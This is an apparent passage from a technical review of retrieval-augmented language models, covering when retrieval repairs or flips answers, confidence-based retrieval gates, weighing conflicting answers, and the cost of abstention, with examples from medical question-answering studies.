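A modest loss of repairs can outweigh a large fall in flips. Suppose training cuts the flip rate in the first section's invented test from 11.4% to 5% but cuts the repair rate from 30% to 20%. For questions that the model answers correctly 70% of the time closed-book, the gain from retrieval rises from 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points. For questions about a hospital's own protocols, where closed-book accuracy might be 40%, the gain falls from 13.4 to 10.0 points. At these rates, the training improves accuracy with retrieval only where closed-book accuracy is above about 61%.

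## When should a system skip retrieval, keep its own answer or abstain?

Before searching, a system can estimate whether the model needs retrieved passages. If it does search and the passages contradict the model's closed-book answer, it can keep that answer, adopt the passages' answer or abstain. The best option depends on how likely each answer is to be right and how harmful a wrong answer would be.

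### Searching only when the model seems unsure

Adaptive retrieval means searching only when the model probably can't answer from memory. In the basic version, the model first answers from memory, and the system calculates a confidence score, such as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If the score is above a threshold, the system returns that answer without searching, so no passage can change it. Otherwise, the system retrieves passages and the model answers again.

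*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reviews other triggers for retrieval. FLARE drafts the next sentence and searches if any token in the draft has a low probability. SeaKR uses the model's internal states to decide when to search, and Self-RAG trains the model to write special tokens that request a search.

*Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) proves a limit on how much such a gate can improve accuracy. A perfect gate would be right whenever the closed-book answer or the answer with passages was right. Compared with the better of "always retrieve" and "never retrieve", it would gain as many correct answers as there are repairs or flips, whichever is fewer. The first section's invented test had 90 repairs and 80 flips per 1,000 questions, so a perfect gate would score 79%, 8 points more than always retrieving.

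Their experiments also count harmful flips directly, which most of the medical studies do not. Two Qwen3 models answered about 2,000 questions from each dataset, both closed-book and with five passages. The passages came either from a small pool for each question, which usually contained the answer, or from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The flip rates below are calculated from the published counts. The last column compares a confidence gate with the best policy that ignores confidence, with both limited to an average of at most two passages per question.

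| Questions, model and source | Closed-book (%) | Five passages (%) | Repairs (% of all questions) | Flips (% of all questions) | Flip rate (%) | Gain from gate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pool | 54.1 | 84.1 | 33.7 | 3.7 | 6.8 | +1.1 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pool | 23.7 | 65.9 | 44.3 | 2.1 | 8.9 | +0.2 |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 54.1 | 55.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 24.4 | +5.1 |
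| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 23.7 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 8.4 | 35.4 | +0.6 |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 68.2 | 61.6 | 9.2 | 15.8 | 23.2 | +1.0 |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 34.8 | 34.6 | 12.3 | 12.5 | 35.9 | +3.5 |

On the same TriviaQA questions, switching from the pools to Wikipedia raised the 8B model's flip rate from 7% to 24%. The gate helped most on Wikipedia, where there were many flips to avoid, but the 32B model's gain shrank from 3.5 points to 0.6 under exact-match scoring.

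The gate captured only part of the possible gain because confidence is an imperfect guide to whether retrieval will repair an answer or flip it. Dong and colleagues measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen repaired question had lower closed-book confidence than a randomly chosen flipped one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the signal is useless, and 1 means it is perfect. For the first passage, confidence scored between 0.63 and 0.74. Confidence was little better than chance at predicting whether a question needed five passages instead of one.

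The gate also takes time, because the model has to write a closed-book answer to every question, which took nearly as long as answering with one passage. A gate was faster than always reading one passage only if it skipped the search for at least 73% to 96% of questions, depending on the setting. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) similarly reports that a gate based on the model's stated confidence saved searches but not tokens.

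A gate that skips some searches can still be worthwhile when searching uses the most resources. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), retrieving only for the 25% of TriviaQA questions on which Qwen3-4B was least confident gave about half the accuracy gain of retrieving for every question.

### How well does confidence work in medicine?

It matters whether a system measures confidence before or after adding passages, because unrelated passages can make a model much surer of its wrong answers. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, recorded the probability that models gave to their preferred option on multiple-choice medical questions. On MedMCQA without passages, Phi-3.5 averaged 62% when it was right and 51% when it was wrong. With three unrelated passages before the question, the averages rose to 90% and 80%.

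Confidence measured before retrieval avoids this problem, but it isn't informative for every model. Llama-3.1-8B gave its preferred option a probability of 27% or 28% whether it was right or wrong, barely above the 25% that each of four options would get in an even split.

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that uses a model's confidence to decide whether to retrieve. Qwen2.5-32B answered 500 questions from each of three medical benchmarks. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

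| Benchmark | Closed-book (%) | With retrieval (%) | AUROC | Repairs | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing exam) | 72.2 | 74.6 | 0.78 | 23 | 17 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical | 80.8 | 79.4 | 0.89 | 11 | 13 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist) | 14.8 | 26.0 | 0.51 | 66 | 13 |

Confidence separated right from wrong answers well on the two easier benchmarks, where retrieval changed little. On the specialist questions, where retrieval added 11 points, five ways of measuring confidence failed, including asking the model to rate its own certainty. Statistical corrections raised the AUROC there to no more than 0.507, which is about chance. The counts of repairs and flips are approximate, since they don't quite match the changes in accuracy.

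Part of this failure was probably unavoidable. Each specialist question had ten options, so a model that knew 5% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 15%. Nearly two-thirds of its right answers would be lucky guesses, which no measure of confidence could distinguish from its wrong guesses.

Guessing can't explain the results for stronger models, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 41% of a specialist sample correctly, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.41, so it tended to be slightly more confident when wrong. Qwen3.7-Plus had the highest AUROC, 0.61, down from 0.87 on MedQA. These samples had only 200 questions each.

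She and colleagues recommend retrieving by default unless someone has checked the confidence signal on the kind of question the system will face. Dong and colleagues' results support this for Qwen2.5-32B. Retrieval turned correct answers into wrong ones on 13 of 500 specialist questions, so even perfect choices about when to retrieve could beat constant retrieval by only 2.6 percentage points.

The advice is less well supported for stronger models. She et al. report only closed-book results for the five larger models, and retrieval lowered the strongest models' accuracy in Kim et al.'s exam tests. The passages also came from MedQA's training set, not from guidelines or research articles, so the size of the gain may differ with a hospital's collection.

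### Weighing two answers that disagree

When a system has both a closed-book answer and an answer from a passage, it can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each is right. Suppose that the model's answer is right 85% of the time and the passage's 60%, that their errors are independent, and that two wrong answers never match.

| Case | Probability before comparing the answers | Probability given that they disagree |
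|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.51 | 0 |
| Only the model right | 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Only the passage right | 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Neither right | 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06 | 0.12 |

The two answers disagree, which rules out the first row, so we divide the other three by their total, 0.49. The probability that the model's answer is right falls well below the original 85%, but it is still almost four times the probability that the passage's answer is right.

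Whether a 0.69 probability of being right is enough to justify answering depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − c(1 − p). This is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). If c is 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the system should keep the model's answer. If c is 3, the threshold is 0.75 and the system should abstain.

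The assumption of independence often fails. If a model learned a popular myth from the same web pages that the retriever returns, both sources give the same wrong answer, and no disagreement prompts a check. Accuracy also varies by question type, and a question that is easy for one source may be hard for the other. In this invented breakdown, the overall averages are still 85% and 60%.

| Type of question | Model right (%) | Passage right (%) | Model right, given disagreement | Passage right | Neither |
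|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established medicine (80% of questions) | 95 | 55 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Recent changes (20% of questions) | 45 | 80 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

A rule based on the overall averages would keep the model's answer in both rows. For recent changes, that would usually be a mistake.

### Setting the trust in the passages

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no fixed rule for settling such conflicts can suit every system. They score a method by its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining on everything scores 0. A method that scores 70 when the context is right and −70 when the context is wrong averages 56 if 90% of contexts are right, 0 if half are, and −56 if 10% are. A system that knows the share of right contexts can adjust its behaviour to match.

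GRACE tests this with questions paired with facts from the knowledge base Wikidata. Each question has four versions, in which the facts include the correct answer, lack it, replace it with a false one, or include both the correct and false answers. No existing method tested did well on both the version with the correct answer and the version with the false one.

Measuring how strongly the context changes the model's predictions did not show when the model should keep its own answer. AdaCAD, a form of context-aware decoding, gives the context more weight when the context changes the predictions more. With false contexts, the average weight was 0.375 when Llama-3.1-8B knew the right answer and 0.367 when it didn't. The size of the change can indicate a conflict between the context and the model's own answer, but not which is right. In 267 cases where Llama knew the answer and the context was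 false, AdaCAD answered wrongly 70% of the time, compared with 20% for ordinary reading. Most of the remaining replies from ordinary reading were abstentions.

Pham and Tran's own system works in four steps.

1. The model writes short notes on what it knows about the facts in the context. It does this six times, because it tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses.
2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true.
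3. The model reads the question, the context and the notes, and reports both the context's answer and its own.
4. A selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, adjusts for how far the operator trusts the context, and picks the likeliest. If that answer's probability is not above 50%, the system abstains.

The operator states this trust as π, the share of context answers expected to be right. In the selector's training data, that share was 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. If the selector gives a context answer a 40% chance of being right, the answer's odds are 0.67. An operator with a well-kept guideline collection might set π to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, which is 12 times the training odds. Multiplying the answer's odds by 12 raises them to 8, or a probability of 89%. With π at 10%, the probability would fall to 18%.

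On GRACE, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, against 29.4 for the best alternative, and 35.0 with Llama-3.1-8B, against 27.5. In the 267 cases above, it was right 32% of the time and wrong 16.5%. Its lead was largest when most contexts were false and disappeared when nearly all were true. These are development results. In the tests that varied the share of true contexts, Pham and Tran set π to the correct value, whereas a hospital would have to estimate π from a checked sample.

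The system did less well on new data. On the ClashEval questions, where 89% of the documents contained an altered answer, the Llama version scored −29.1, which was 11 points better than ordinary reading but worse than abstaining on every question. The selector gave its answers an average 49% probability of being correct, but only 18% were. On questions about housing law, which the model usually couldn't answer on its own, the Qwen version scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for ordinary reading.

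### What an abstention costs

Abstaining avoids a possible wrong answer but gives up a possible right one. MedRGB, a 2024 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, shows how large that loss can be. Its "insufficient information" test prompted models to answer from their own knowledge if they were certain and all the documents were irrelevant, and otherwise to choose "Insufficient Information".

One question was about a woman with a first episode of hives. The model correctly chose to treat the symptoms when it had no documents, but when given five irrelevant ones, it replied that it did not have enough information.

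The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results with five irrelevant documents. The last three columns compare these results with its closed-book answers, which came from a different prompt. The final column gives the value of c above which the abstentions were worthwhile overall.

| Dataset | Right closed-book (%) | Right with irrelevant documents (%) | Abstained (%) | Right answers lost (points) | Wrong answers avoided (points) | Break-even cost of an error |
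|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 82.9 | 9.4 | 90.0 | 73.5 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| PubMedQA | 47.0 | 0.8 | 97.2 | 46.2 | 51.0 | 0.9 |
| MedQA | 79.2 | 54.6 | 31.7 | 24.6 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| MMLU, medical | 88.3 | 43.5 | 52.4 | 44.8 | 7.6 | 5.9 |

On PubMedQA, where the model was usually wrong without documents, abstaining helped even if errors were weighted no more heavily than right answers. On the medical MMLU questions, it helped only if errors were weighted about six times as heavily, which could be reasonable for a question about a drug dose.

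The size of the loss depends heavily on the set-up. With 20 irrelevant documents instead of five, GPT-4o-mini abstained on only 3% of MedQA questions and got 73.4% right. When the model in Fasolino's test was told to use only the passages it was given, it abstained every time they were irrelevant.

### Missing, distracting and conflicting evidence

*Toward Robust RALMs* (Park and Lee, 2024) tested three ways retrieved passages can fail a model. In the unanswerable case, none of the top five passages contained the answer, and the model was instructed to reply "unanswerable". On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini did so 44% of the time and gave a wrong answer 54% of the time. A small Gemma model replied "unanswerable" in 52% of these cases, but also in 29% of the cases where the passages did contain the answer. A high abstention rate can therefore mean that a model abstains too readily.

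The adversarial case adds a distracting passage. GPT-4o-mini kept its correct "unanswerable" label on 85% of questions after this passage was added, compared with 93% after a random passage. The conflicting case adds one passage that supports a false answer. When asked to look for these conflicts, GPT-4o-mini detected only 12% of them. In a separate test on questions it had answered correctly with the original passages, it switched to the false answer 16% of the time.

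Small models have since become much better at abstaining when evidence is missing, at least under some prompts, but not when it is false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. When told to abstain if the context was insufficient, they answered at most 3% of questions whose passages lacked the answer. When one passage supported a false answer, they answered 41.6% of questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the falsehood. The models were told to judge whether the passages contained enough information, and a false passage can easily appear to contain enough.

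Setiawan also tried comparing the answer from the passages with a closed-book answer. The system abstained if the two differed and the model was at least 50% confident in the closed-book answer. This cut the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but also discarded many correct answers. A second check used a separate model to test whether any passage contradicted the closed-book answer. It recovered many of the lost answers but failed when the closed-book answer and the false passage shared an error, which is the lack of independence described earlier.

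Wording can greatly change how often a model abstains, even when the evidence stays the same. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier reply from the assistant lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 32 points when the evidence was neutral. A user who insisted on a claim raised gpt-oss's rate by 41 points. Showing a model its own closed-book answer before the passages could therefore make it less likely to abstain.

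### When memory is the wrong default

A system that favours memory will do worst on new drugs, revised guidelines and patients' records, where retrieval is most needed.

When a guideline has been revised, a model may still be very confident in the old advice because it was standard for years and appeared often in the training data. A confidence gate would then skip the search that could have found the new advice. Even after a search, a filter or a conflict rule that favors the model's memory could reject the new advice. None of the gates in this section was tested on revised guidelines, so nobody has measured how often this happens.

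The closest evidence on new drugs comes from *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), which tested 27 models on questions about *Minecraft* items added after the date of the document collection. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3-32B replied that the item didn't exist and so would give none. The correct answer is 4 points. A model that made the same mistake about a newly approved drug could tell a doctor that the drug doesn't exist. Neither larger nor newer models were reliably better at abstaining when they lacked the answer.

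The model's confidence matters even less for questions about a patient's records. A model can't know this morning's potassium level from training, so the system should find the record or abstain.

Developers can avoid relying on confidence in these cases by always running a search for certain types of question, such as those about a named patient or a recently approved drug. She and colleagues suggest other signals from outside the model, including classifiers for the type of question and estimates of what the collection covers. The system also needs to abstain when the search finds nothing useful, and more searching can make it less likely to do so. In *DeclineCraft*, a single search made models better at admitting a gap in 38 of 40 configurations. Letting them request up to two more rounds made them worse at this in 30 of the 40, while average accuracy on answerable questions rose only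 from 68.5% to 69.3%.
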